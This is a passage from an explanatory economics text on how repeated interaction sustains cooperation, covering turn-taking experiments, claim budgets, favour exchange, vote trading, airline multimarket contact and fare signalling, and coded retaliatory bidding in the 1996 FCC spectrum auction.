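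However, adding 100 meant that players gave up more by conceding on a low number, and it also raised alternation's advantage over the best cutoff from 4 per cent to 33 per cent. The experiment shows that people can coordinate on turns when enough is at stake, but it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Cutoffs are also harder to police than turns. Anyone can see when a player enters out of turn, but if X cannot see Y's number, X cannot tell whether Y entered with a 5 or cheated with a 1. Players who drew a 2 entered 29 per cent of the time when their partners would see the number afterwards, and 54 per cent of the time when their partners would not.

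Kaplan and Ruffle calculated that alternation in an endless version of the small-number game requires a δ of at least 0.68. The parking-space formula gives only 0.5 for v = 1/3 because it assumes that every round is worth the same. In the small-number game, a player who draws a 5 while waiting has more reason than usual to enter out of turn. In the experiment, everyone knew that round 80 was the last. In the large-number game with numbers shown, players stayed out in about 40 per cent of decisions until round 78, then in 23 per cent and finally in 5 per cent, so much of their earlier restraint must have been strategic.

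Taxi drivers use both methods. At a stand they queue, because they are all in the same place and any of them can take the next passenger. When someone phones for a cab, the dispatcher announces the address and a free driver nearby takes the job.

### When second place is worth having

A party that never gets the parking space will fight for it, because v is better than nothing. In the game that economists call the battle of the sexes, the loser has less reason to fight. Two people want to go out together but prefer different places. In the version used by Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, the player whose favourite they chose earned 15 and the other earned 9. If they failed to coordinate, both earned nothing. (Players could also choose actions in between, with payoffs to match.)

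Twenty pairs at the California Institute of Technology played 40 rounds, knowing each other's payoffs. By the end, 40 per cent of pairs were alternating, 30 per cent had settled on one player's favourite place, and 30 per cent had done neither. A player who got 9 at the partner's favourite place would get 0 by insisting on the other, unless the partner gave in, so an unequal arrangement can last without any threat.

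Turn-taking was much rarer when players knew only their own payoffs and one player's favourite paid more than the other's. Only 5 per cent of pairs alternated, and 65 per cent settled on one player's favourite. It is hard to offer a fair exchange without knowing what the other player wants. These figures probably understate turn-taking, because Arifovic and Ledyard classified pairs by their last four rounds, so a pair that swapped every five rounds could be counted as settled. Something like this happened in about 16 per cent of their experiments.

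People also coordinate better when they can see each other's moves before committing to a choice. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, recruited 284 pairs online for a game about two former partners who want to avoid each other at two coffee shops, one better than the other. If both players picked the same shop, neither earned anything. Pairs who chose simultaneously earned about 70 per cent of the possible total, while pairs who could watch each other move and change direction earned 84 per cent. When the better shop was worth only twice as much as the other, the pairs who could watch each other often worked out who would go where afresh in each round. When it was worth four times as much, they settled into more predictable patterns.

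Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) found that players who had successfully taken turns also taught the practice to new partners.

### Rationing claims of urgency

Suppose X and Y share a car, and a neutral administrator decides who has it each day. A day's use is worth 4 to a party with an urgent need and 1 to a party without one. Each party has an urgent need on half the days, and only that party knows which. If the administrator could see the needs and tossed a coin when they were equal, each party would average 1.625 a day. But if the administrator has to ask, both will say "urgent" every day. The administrator then has to toss a coin every day, and each party averages 1.25, the same as from a fixed rota.

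Charging for the car would discourage exaggeration. Guo and Horner say that without money, the only way to get truthful answers is to make future allocations depend on present ones. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how to do this when many decisions come up together. Each party gets a budget of claims that matches how often it is expected to have each level of need. In the car example, each party must mark exactly half the days as urgent.

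In a four-day example, X urgently needs the car on Monday and Wednesday, and Y urgently needs it on Wednesday and Thursday. Each marks their own urgent days. X gets the car on Monday, which only X marked, and Y gets it on Thursday, which only Y marked. The administrator tosses a coin for Tuesday, which neither marked, and for Wednesday, which both did.

X could have marked Tuesday instead of Monday but had no reason to. As far as X knows, Y is equally likely to mark or not mark any day. If X marks a day, it gets the car for certain when Y hasn't marked it and half the time when Y has, a chance of 3/4 overall. If X doesn't mark the day, its chance is 1/4. A mark therefore adds one half to X's chance on any day, which is worth 2 on an urgent day and 0.5 on an ordinary one. Since X must mark exactly two days, it does best to mark the ones it cares about most.

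Sometimes the budget forces a party to lie. If X has three urgent days out of four, it must leave one of them unmarked, and if it has only one, it must mark an ordinary day. These errors matter less as the number of days grows, because the share of urgent days gets closer to one half:

| Days decided together | Average share of days misreported | Average value per party per day |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | n/a | 1.25 |
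| 2 | 25% | 1.44 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.48 |
| 100 | 4% | 1.60 |
| Needs fully known | 0% | 1.625 |

Linking just two days achieves half the possible gain. The budget also protects honest parties. If X marks its most urgent days and breaks ties at random, its average is the same whichever days Y marks.

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a general version of this. Their method can approximate any decision rule, provided no other rule would give everybody at least as much on average and somebody more. As the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium gives the parties close to what they would get if the administrator knew the truth. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the published paper, but the theorem still holds.

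The conditions are demanding. Somebody has to enforce the budget, and the administrator must know how often each need arises, since a party with urgent needs on 80 per cent of days would suffer under a budget of 50 per cent. The theorem also assumes that needs are independent, both between the parties and from one decision to the next. With only two levels of need, X gains nothing by predicting Y's marks, because a mark adds one half to X's chance whatever Y does. But with three levels, if X knew that Y would make its lowest claim on Friday, X could win the car just as surely with a middling claim and save its top claim for another day.

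Enforcement also matters in practice. Kaplan and Ruffle describe an experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm in which people voted repeatedly and could exaggerate how much they cared. Allowing people only a fixed number of strong claims improved the results. Without that limit, people cooperated little, although letting them decide four rounds at once helped somewhat.

### Keeping accounts of favours

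Two parties can limit each other's claims without an administrator if they keep count of favours. Suppose that in each round X has a one-in-four chance of receiving a good, Y has the same chance, and otherwise neither does. The good is worth 1 to the recipient and 3 to the other party. Nobody can store it, and only the recipient knows that it has arrived.

If X gives Y nothing this round, Y can't tell whether X had nothing to give or kept the good for itself, so the grim trigger would soon end cooperation by accident. In 2001 Markus Möbius proposed a more forgiving arrangement, in which the parties behave as if exchanging chips. A party that gives up a good receives a chip from the other, and a party without chips can't receive another favour until it has done one. X earns no chip in a round when it gives nothing, so Y doesn't have to punish it.

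Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, proved that such accounts can bring two sufficiently patient parties as close as they like to full efficiency. The number of chips matters. If there are N in total, the parties can divide them in N + 1 ways, and over a long relationship each division is equally common. X keeps a good for itself only when it already holds every chip, so one favour in N + 1 goes undone. More chips mean fewer missed favours, but they also make each chip less valuable, because a party that already has several is in little danger of running out. In this example the trade-off looks like this:

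| Chips in total | Favours left undone | Lowest δ at which both keep to the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 0.993 |

If the parties tried to use ten chips at δ = 0.9, a party with nine would keep its good, since a tenth chip would be worth less to it than the good. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, showed that the loss shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ, so to halve the loss, the parties must cut 1 − δ to a quarter of its value. More complex arrangements can reduce the loss at a given δ, but they can't make it shrink faster as δ approaches 1.

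These arrangements can still be worthwhile. If the parties keep a simple tally of favours, a run of luck can leave one of them with all the chips and stop favours in one direction, although neither has done anything wrong. In *Trading Favors*, Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008) found that both parties can do considerably better if the amount owed for a favour depends on the current balance and debts change over time. In the best arrangements, the party that is behind has part of its debt forgiven during periods without favours. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, Abdulkadiroglu and Bagwell (2013) also found that letting a debt shrink during such periods can improve on a simple tally.

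Simple tallies of favours work less well when the favours differ in value. If X's favours are worth more than Y's, exchanging them one for one may not be efficient. Olszewski and Safronov suggest giving a chip for some favours only with a certain probability, which works like giving a fraction of a chip. But if needs come in three or more degrees, even this may fall well short of efficiency. With more than two parties, several people may do or receive a favour together, and the parties have to decide who owes whom.

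People keep a running balance of favours less than the theory might suggest. In the experiment reported in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024), both players could do a favour in every round. The cost was either low or high, and only the giver knew which. Favours were worth doing only when the cost was low. Players scored an average of 63 per cent on an index of efficiency. Strategies based on a running balance explained between 10 and 30 per cent of the data. More than 61 per cent fitted one of two simpler rules: never do a favour, or do one whenever the cost is low.

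Showing players the balance on screen made account-keeping about 10 percentage points more common, although players could already work out the balance from the history. Degan and colleagues found no significant use of accounts that required a player in debt to do very expensive favours, even where these would have earned players more. Players seemed more willing to reward a generous partner than to demand a costly repayment.

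### Swapping votes

Voters also can't easily show how much they care. Jackson and Sonnenschein describe two people choosing between two options. If they disagree, the vote is tied, and both have reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel. But if they have two such decisions to make, each can truthfully say which decision matters more to them.

Legislators can do something similar by trading votes, a practice often called logrolling. One legislator supports a bill that matters to a colleague, who returns the favour on another bill. Both expect to gain, as X and Y do when they exchange concessions. But each vote also affects legislators outside the trade, which can turn the expected gain into a loss.

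Suppose A, B and C vote by majority on six local projects, two in each legislator's district. Each project is worth 3 to the legislator whose district gets it and −2 to each of the others. Without trading, every project fails by two votes to one. If A and B each agree to vote for one of the other's projects, both projects pass, and A and B each gain 1 while C loses 4. A and C can make the same bargain over two more projects, and B and C over the last two. All six then pass. Each legislator gains 6 from their own projects and loses 8 from the others, so each ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had traded.

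William Riker and Steven Brams called this the paradox of vote trading in 1973. No legislator can escape it by refusing to trade. If A turns B down, A gives up a gain of 1 and still loses 4 when B and C trade.

The paradox depends on the size of the benefits. If a project is worth more than 2 to its sponsor, a pair gains by trading. But all three people benefit from passing all six projects only if each is worth more than 4. When each project is worth between 2 and 4, every trade benefits the two people making it, but passing all six leaves everyone worse off.

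If the legislators face similar bills every session, they could agree not to trade. If any breach would lead all three pairs to trade in every later session, two legislators who broke the agreement would each gain 1 once and lose 2 in each of those later sessions, so the threshold is 1/3. But A and B might instead form a lasting alliance and refuse to trade with C, which weakens the threat. A and B would then each gain 1 every session at C's expense.

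In their 2019 theory of vote trading, Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey treated votes as ballots that change hands, so nobody could break a promise. They assumed that voters make a trade whenever everyone taking part gains from it. They proved that such trades can always lead to a stable allocation of votes, where no further trade would benefit everyone taking part. This holds for any number of voters and issues, as long as what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on the other issues.

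If groups of any size can trade, a stable outcome can't be one that everybody would prefer to change. In the example, this rules out passing all six projects, since A, B and C could agree to cancel them. The paradox can therefore arise only if there is some limit on who can trade with whom. Even without such a limit, trading may not produce the set of decisions that would beat every alternative in a majority vote, unless there are only three voters or two issues. And if voters look ahead to the trades that may follow their own, there may be no stable outcome.

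In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Casella and Palfrey tested the version with trades between pairs. Participants' votes moved towards stable allocations, and each person ended up with broadly the number of votes the theory predicted. But the results only weakly supported the theory's claim that people reach those allocations through a series of mutually beneficial trades.

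## Airline fares and competition on many routes

Two airlines compete for passengers on the routes they share. Someone flying from Dallas to Chicago buys one ticket from one airline, so each sale is a rival good. An airline cooperates by keeping its fare high and giving up sales it could have taken, and it defects by undercutting the other. If both cooperate, both earn more, but the extra money comes from passengers, who lose out, as C did when A and B traded votes.

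Large American airlines meet one another on hundreds of routes, so a fare cut on one route can bring retaliation on any other. Economists call this overlap multimarket contact. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) works out the conditions under which it helps firms keep prices high.

### Two routes, one punishment

Suppose two airlines with equal costs fly the same route. Passengers take the cheaper airline and split evenly if the fares are equal. At the fare that suits the airlines best, each earns 1 per round. An airline that undercuts slightly takes all the passengers and earns almost 2. The other then cuts its fare to cost for good, and neither earns anything afterwards. With T = 2, R = 1 and P = 0, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or 0.5. (S is also 0, so this is a borderline prisoner's dilemma.)

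On a second route the profits are the same, but the airlines can change their fares only every other round. A defector enjoys two rounds of extra sales before the other can respond, so it gains 1 + δ. Its losses begin two rounds later and come to δ² + δ³ + …, or δ²/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

δ²/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δ, which simplifies to δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.71.

Now suppose each airline responds to undercutting on either route by cutting its fares on both as soon as it can. A defector does best to undercut on both routes at once, which gains it 2 + δ and costs it (δ + δ²)/(1 − δ) later. Cooperation pays if

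(δ + δ²)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + δ, which simplifies to δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62.

Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, uses these three thresholds to illustrate Bernheim and Whinston's theory. At δ = 0.65, the airlines can cooperate on the second route only if they link it to the first:

| | Gain from undercutting | Later loss | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route alone | 1 | 1.86 | 0.86 |
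| Second route alone | 1.65 | 1.21 | −0.44 |
| Both routes linked | 2.65 | 3.06 | 0.41 |

The threat on the first route is larger than it needs to be, and the excess makes up for the shortfall on the second. Linking also helps when δ is slightly below the pooled threshold. At δ = 0.6, the excess of 0.5 does not cover the shortfall of 0.7 at the full fare, but the airlines can still keep the second fare high enough to earn five-sevenths of the full profit on that route. Without the link, they would earn nothing there.

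Two airlines can gain by cooperating over fares on a single route, whereas X and Y needed a second item to have anything to trade. Linking routes only lets the airlines punish defection more heavily.

### Why a hundred identical routes may be no better than one

If the two routes had been identical, linking them would not have made cooperation easier to sustain. An airline that undercuts on both gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is still 0.5. With a hundred identical routes, it gains 100 once and loses 100 in every later round. An airline that expects retaliation on every route has a reason to undercut on all of them, so its gain from defecting grows in proportion to its later losses.

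Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result is that meeting in several markets does not help firms keep prices high if the firms are alike, the markets are alike and steady, every dollar of profit matters equally, and each firm can see what the others charge. If any of these assumptions fails, contact across markets can help.

Airlines differ most obviously in their hubs, the airports where they gather passengers for connecting flights. Suppose one route starts at A's hub and another at B's, and each is worth 4 in total at the best fare. When fares are equal, each airline carries three-quarters of the passengers on the route from its own hub because it has more flights there, but either could win all the passengers on a route with a small fare cut. On the route from A's hub, A earns 3 by cooperating and could take 4 by undercutting, so its threshold is 1/4. B earns 1 and could take 4, so its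 threshold is 3/4. These positions are reversed on the other route. If the airlines treat the routes separately, a δ of 0.6 is too low for cooperation on either. If they link the routes, each accepts a small share at the other's hub to protect its large share at its own. Each earns 4 in total and could take 8 by undercutting on both routes, so the threshold falls to 0.5 and cooperation is possible.

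Linkage may matter less when rivals' advantages do not mirror each other like this. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two firms lead both markets. They estimated what each firm would gain by undercutting the other and lose by being punished, then calculated which prices the firms could sustain with and without linkage. Linkage made little difference. They thought one likely reason was that the two firms did not each have the stronger brand in a different market.

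Linking identical routes can also help sustain cooperation if each extra unit of profit matters less to a firm than the last. This may happen when managers' bonuses are capped, or when a firm short of cash has to borrow at a high rate. Suppose an airline values its first unit of profit in a round at 8, the second at 4, the third at 2 and the fourth at 1. Cooperating on both routes brings it 2 units, worth 12.

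- If the other airline retaliates only on the route where the cut occurred, a defector can undercut on one route. It earns 3 units once, worth 14, and 1 unit in each later round, worth 8. It gains 2 and then loses 4 a round, so the threshold is 2/6, or 1/3.
- If the other airline retaliates on both routes, a defector undercuts on both. It earns 4 units once, worth 15, and then nothing. It gains 3 and then loses 12 a round, so the threshold is 3/15, or 1/5.

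Changing demand creates another exception. Undercutting is most tempting in a busy round, when there are more sales to take than in an average later round. Suppose cooperation earns each airline 3 in a busy round and 1 in a quiet one, and the two are equally likely. At δ = 0.55, the airlines cannot sustain the full fare in busy rounds. They can at best cooperate on a lower fare in those rounds, which earns them 64 per cent of the full profit on average. With two such routes whose demand varies independently, they can earn 90 per cent, because both routes are busy in only a quarter of rounds. Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket Contact under Demand Fluctuations*, proved that the total profit lost shrinks towards zero as the number of markets grows, provided δ lies in a middle range (here between 0.5 and 0.6). Above that range, one market is enough for full cooperation, and below it the airlines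 cannot cooperate at all, however many markets they share.

### When cuts are secret

If an airline can't see its rival's discounts, it has to judge from its own sales whether the rival is cheating, but a bad month may only mean that few people wanted to fly. Suppose a route does badly 10 per cent of the time when the rival cooperates and 30 per cent of the time when it cheats. On a single route, an airline that retaliates after every bad month will retaliate by mistake one month in ten. If it shares a hundred such routes with its rival, it can wait until more than twenty do badly in the same month. This will happen by chance less than once in a thousand months, but more than 98 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating everywhere.

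Hitoshi Matsushima showed that firms that meet in enough markets can come close to full cooperation in this way whenever they could have cooperated with perfect information. It is harder to deter a firm from cheating in only a few markets, where it can blame bad luck.

Contact in only two markets may not be enough to help firms cooperate. Thomas considered firms that forgive a bad result in one market but punish bad results in both more severely. If bad luck is rare, a firm can cheat in one market and escape the heavier punishment because the other market will probably do well. Linking the markets therefore helps only if sales are unpredictable enough, although unpredictability makes cooperation harder in a single market. If firms instead stop cooperating in both markets after a bad result in either, linkage can destroy cooperation that would have survived in a single market.

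### Fare codes and expiry dates

Retaliation on another route works only if the other airline recognises it. Airlines have thousands of routes and change their fares constantly, so a cut meant as punishment can look like a new defection and provoke more retaliation. In December 1992 the US government sued eight large airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. The company, which the airlines jointly owned, collected their fares every weekday and sent them to the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. The government alleged that the airlines had used the company's system to fix prices between 1988 and 1990.

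The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) explains how an airline could give a fare a "first ticket date", when it was due to go on sale, or a "last ticket date", when it was due to end. Neither date was binding. The airline could also attach a footnote with a code, and using the same code on two routes showed that it regarded them as connected. Other airlines had software that sorted the fares and found these patterns. Travel agents usually saw one route at a time and never saw the footnote codes.

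The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) gives an example from April 1989. American offered discounts on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta had many empty seats on the route and offered the same discounts on all its flights. American then took three steps:

1. It extended its own discounts to all its Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
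2. It filed the original discounts again, restricted to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future.
3. It filed discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same prices, footnote code and last ticket date as on Dallas–Chicago.

A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and offered new ones on only two flights. American then ended the Atlanta discounts early. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

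Airlines could also use first ticket dates to negotiate increases. One would file higher fares to start in two weeks, and the others would match them or propose something different. They would keep postponing the date until everyone had filed the same fares. Nobody could buy a ticket at the proposed fare before then, so an airline lost no sales by proposing an increase first. If one airline resisted, the others could file low fares on its important routes and offer to remove them once it agreed.

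The government said it had found more than fifty agreements that raised fares on hundreds of routes. An economist working for the government studied 29 of the 400 routes affected by one agreement and estimated that passengers had overpaid by at least $11 million on those 29.

The airlines settled before trial without admitting anything, so no court tested these claims. Last ticket dates could have had the innocent purpose of warning passengers that a fare was about to rise, but by the Department of Justice's count, the dates were wrong 54 per cent of the time. The note by Delta's employee is better evidence, because it shows that at least one person at Delta understood American's fares as the government did.

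The settlement banned the airlines from using first ticket dates and linking codes for ten years, and allowed last ticket dates mainly for advertised sales. An airline could still answer a fare cut on one route with a cut on another, but it would have to use fares that passengers could buy, without a code to show which cut it was answering. Bidders in a 1996 auction of radio licences faced the same problem of making retaliation recognisable.

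### Do fares rise where airlines meet often?

Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, examined fares on the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States between 1984 and 1988. They found higher fares on routes where the competing airlines also met on many other routes. Fares were about 5 per cent higher on a route at the 75th percentile of such contact than on one at the 25th. The industry used "golden rule" to mean not undercutting other airlines on shared routes.

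But airlines choose where to fly, so contact may not be the cause of higher fares. Large airlines may all want to serve cities with many business travellers, where fares would be high anyway. Evans and Kessides addressed part of this problem by comparing each route with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between routes. This comparison doesn't help if a local boom raises fares and attracts another large airline in the same year.

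Ciliberto and Williams (2014), in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, tried to separate cause from selection by using airport gates. An airline that leases gates at both ends of a route is more likely to fly it, but it can't easily change its leases when demand changes. In 1990, 41 per cent of gates at the largest American airports were on leases of more than twenty years. In the 2012 version of the study, Ciliberto and Williams used a tenth of all domestic tickets from 2006 to 2008, covering 17 airlines and 6,366 one-way routes. For the same increase in their measure of contact, they got quite different results with different methods:

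| Routes and method | Rise in fares |
|---|---|
| Evans and Kessides's original estimate | 5% |
| 1,000 largest routes in 2006–08, similar method | 3% |
| All routes with at least two airlines, each compared with itself over time | less than 1% |
| All routes, using gates | 6.5% |
| All routes with at least two airlines, using gates | 8.5% |

The average one-way fare was about $223, so an increase of 3 to 8.5 per cent would be roughly $7 to $19. The estimates that use gates are the largest, which suggests that selection made the other estimates too low. But the gate estimates are valid only if gates affect fares solely through the airlines' choice of routes. An airline that controls most of an airport's gates may also be able to charge more because new competitors can't get in. Ciliberto and Williams allowed for hubs and for the size of each airline's network, though this may not remove the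 whole problem.

They also found that airlines that shared more routes charged more similar fares, and that their fares changed less over time. When contact was 10 per cent higher, the gap between fares and the variation over time were each about 1 per cent lower. This could be a sign of cooperation, but similar costs could produce the same pattern. They then estimated how far each pair of airlines took account of each other's profits. Delta and Alaska, which shared 35 routes in the spring of 2007, did not seem to cooperate. Delta and US Air shared 1,150 routes and set fares almost as if they were one company. Beyond that level, more contact hardly mattered, as the theory predicts, because airlines that already charge the fare that maximizes their joint profit gain nothing from a stronger threat of retaliation.

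Mergers offer a better test because they can increase contact on a route without changing which airlines fly it. If a rival meets one airline on fifty routes and another on a different fifty, it will meet the merged company on all hundred. Orchinik and Remer (2023) studied four US airline mergers and found that the added contact raised fares on many routes that the merging airlines had not both served. A boom on one route is unlikely to explain the higher fares, because the airlines merged for reasons that had little to do with any single route.

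Orchinik and Remer also found a problem with the usual way of studying mergers, which is to compare affected routes with routes that researchers assume the merger didn't affect. Contact between airlines may have risen on those routes too. If fares rose on both sets of routes, the comparison would understate the merger's harm. Orchinik and Remer tried three statistical methods, and the results sometimes differed on whether a merger had raised or lowered fares.

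For comparison, the US Government Accountability Office's *Airline Competition* (2026) cites three especially careful studies of routes that lost a competitor in a merger. Fares on those routes rose by 1 to 8 per cent. If the estimates for contact are about right, meeting the same rivals on many more routes can raise fares as much as losing one of the airlines on the route itself.

### Airlines that don't follow the rule

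Whether the golden rule holds depends on who the rivals are. In *Has The "Golden Rule" Lost Its Aura?*, Chellappa, Sin and Sambamurthy used fares on the 500 busiest routes in 2004 and included Southwest and JetBlue, which earlier research had left out. Contact with these two airlines did not lead to the higher fares that the rule predicts. Both advertised consistently low prices and charged $236 on average, compared with $386 for the other large airlines. Chellappa and colleagues argued that raising fares to match their rivals would have damaged their reputation for low prices. In terms of the theory, Southwest gains less from mutual cooperation than Delta does, so the threat of losing that cooperation deters it less.

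Low-cost airlines have probably saved passengers more than contact between airlines on many routes has cost them. According to the GAO, fares were lower in 2024 than in 2007 after inflation, even with baggage and cancellation fees included, although they were higher in 2012, during a wave of mergers. The cheapest airlines had a larger share of the market by 2022 than in 2007, but one of them, Spirit, stopped flying in May 2026.

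### Staying out of each other's markets

Counting shared routes misses firms that cooperate by avoiding each other. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, extended Bernheim and Whinston's theory to this case. Suppose two firms each have a home market worth M a round to a single firm, or D to each firm if both are there. A firm that enters the other's market earns an extra D at first. The other then enters its market in return, and from the next round each earns 2D instead of M. If entry costs nothing, both stay at home when

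δ ≥ D/(M − D).

This is the same formula as for parking spaces, except that the profit from sharing a market replaces the payoff from quarrelling. If M is 10 and D is 4, the threshold is 2/3. If fiercer competition lowers D to 2, the threshold falls to 1/4. Firms that would compete hard if they met therefore have the most reason to stay out of each other's markets. Two airlines with few routes in common may be competing freely on those routes, as Delta and Alaska seemed to be, while staying off the rest of each other's routes.

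Byford and Gans describe two newspaper publishers on the Murray River in South Australia, Waikerie and Rural Press. Waikerie began selling its paper in Mannum, a town that Rural Press regarded as its own. Rural Press drafted a letter warning that if this continued, "we will have to look at expanding our operations". Waikerie left Mannum at once. The Australian courts ruled that the two had made an illegal agreement and fined them both.

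Such cases are hard to prove without a letter like the one Rural Press wrote. In 2007 the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that regional telephone companies had agreed not to enter one another's territories, and held that staying out of them could be normal business practice. If Waikerie had not defected by selling papers in Mannum, Rural Press would have had no reason to write, and there would have been no letter to use as evidence.

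## Retaliatory bids in the 1996 US spectrum auction

In a US auction of radio licences that began in 1996, some telephone companies warned rivals through the last three digits of their bids, rather than by letter as Rural Press did with Waikerie.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio spectrum in the United States, divided the country into 493 markets and offered three licences for mobile services in each, on frequency blocks D, E and F. The auction ran from 26 August 1996 to 14 January 1997 and raised $2.5 billion, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. Each licence was a rival good because only one company could have the right to use those frequencies in that market.

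The FCC offered all 1,479 licences at once, in what economists call a simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, a company could bid on any licence by raising its price by a minimum amount, typically 5 to 15 per cent. The FCC then published every bid and the bidder's name. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids at all, which took 276 rounds.

Only one company can win a given licence, but competing bids raise the price the winner pays the government. Two rivals can therefore both pay less if each leaves alone the licences the other most wants. In this auction, a company cooperated with a rival by staying out of its markets and defected by bidding there, although the FCC wanted companies to bid against each other.

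### Rochester and Iowa

In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1999), Cramton and Schwartz reconstructed a contest between US West and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota. McLeod was also the high bidder in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa, where no one had bid against it since round 24.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
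| 46 | US West $568,000 | | |
| 52 | McLeod $689,000 | | |
| 55 | US West $723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |
| 68 | | AT&T $371,000 | |

Most bids were in exact thousands of dollars, and 378 was the FCC's number for Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back in round 60 and made one more bid for Rochester. After US West made the same kind of bid for Marshalltown, McLeod gave up Rochester and US West stopped bidding on the Iowa licences. US West had also outbid McLeod in Cedar Rapids, Davenport and Iowa City.

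US West punished McLeod by making it offer an extra $58,000 in Waterloo and $13,000 in Marshalltown to recover its own licences. AT&T later won Waterloo, so McLeod never had to pay the $58,000, but it could not have known that when it gave up Rochester. Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that the punishment cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid it each time. If McLeod had stopped bidding on Waterloo, however, US West would have had to buy a licence it had shown no interest in or pay a penalty for withdrawing its bid. But McLeod had already offered $287,000, so it was likely to offer a little more. A bidder who punishes a rival this way loses only if it misjudges what the rival will pay, whereas X and Y each lose 1.5 in every round of mutual defection.

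Whether McLeod was right to give in depends on how much it valued Rochester. Its next bid would have had to be about $1,165,000. If it valued the licence at $1.2 million, it stood to gain at most $35,000, less than the price increase in Waterloo alone. At a value of $1.5 million, it should probably have kept bidding. It may also have stopped because the price had reached its limit. A company that wanted only Rochester could have ignored US West's threats, because US West could not have raised the price of any other licence it wanted.

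### What the digits added

A company might bid in a new market because it had changed its plans, spotted a bargain, or wanted to keep its bidding rights, which the FCC cut for companies that were not active enough. A rival could therefore fail to recognize a bid as retaliation. Some companies made the message clearer with codes in the last digits of their bids, which added less than $1,000 to a bid. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) translates the codes as "I'll stop bidding in your market if you stop bidding in mine".

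Companies could also use codes to warn a rival before punishing it. In round 117 Mercury made a bid for Lubbock, Texas, that ended in 013, the number for Amarillo, where High Plains had been the high bidder since round 68. High Plains kept bidding for Lubbock. In round 121 Mercury made a bid for Amarillo that ended in 264, the number for Lubbock. High Plains stopped bidding for the Lubbock licence after round 127, and Mercury then made no more bids for Amarillo.

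High Plains almost certainly stopped bidding before it reached its limit. It later paid $2.38 million for a different licence in Lubbock, without the discounts that small companies got on F licences. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that those discounts made an F licence worth about twice as much to such a company. If so, High Plains would have paid up to $4.76 million for the licence it conceded, which Mercury won for $2.33 million.

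Bidders could retaliate without using codes. In round 160, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast responded by bidding $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid of $1,217,000 since round 56. NextWave paid $1,473,000 to get Harrisburg back and let NorthCoast have Canton for $947,011. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a signature, not as a code.

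### Searching 23,157 bids

Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to look for similar exchanges among all 23,157 bids in the auction. It picked out a bid if the company met three conditions:

- It had not bid in that market during the previous ten rounds.
- The rival it was outbidding had taken some licence from it in the previous two rounds.
- It bid for that contested licence within two rounds of retaliating.

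The program found 1,397 such bids in rounds 10 to 40, when most markets were still unsettled, so Cramton and Schwartz considered uncoded bids only after round 40. They checked the remaining 559 candidates by hand and found 37 bouts of retaliation, some covering several markets. In 19, the company that retaliated placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds.

Codes made little difference to the success rate. Companies won 12 of the 23 bouts in which they used codes and 7 of the 14 in which they did not. But Cramton and Schwartz excluded cases in which a single uncoded bid worked at once, because these could have been coincidences, so the second figure may be too low.

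Six of the 153 registered bidders (AT&T, US West, Omnipoint, Mercury, NorthCoast and 21st Century) started 32 of the 37 bouts. Together they won 476 licences, or about 40 per cent of the spectrum weighted by population.

Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Department of Justice on the bidding, cautioned that the patterns might be coincidental and made no claim about what any bidder intended. This caution matters most for the uncoded bids, because a company that usually bids in round thousands is unlikely to end a bid with the number of a market it is fighting over by accident. Mercury did not really deny sending messages. It called the practice "gamesmanship" that let competitors know what mattered to it, according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century in November 1998. All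 three settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998).

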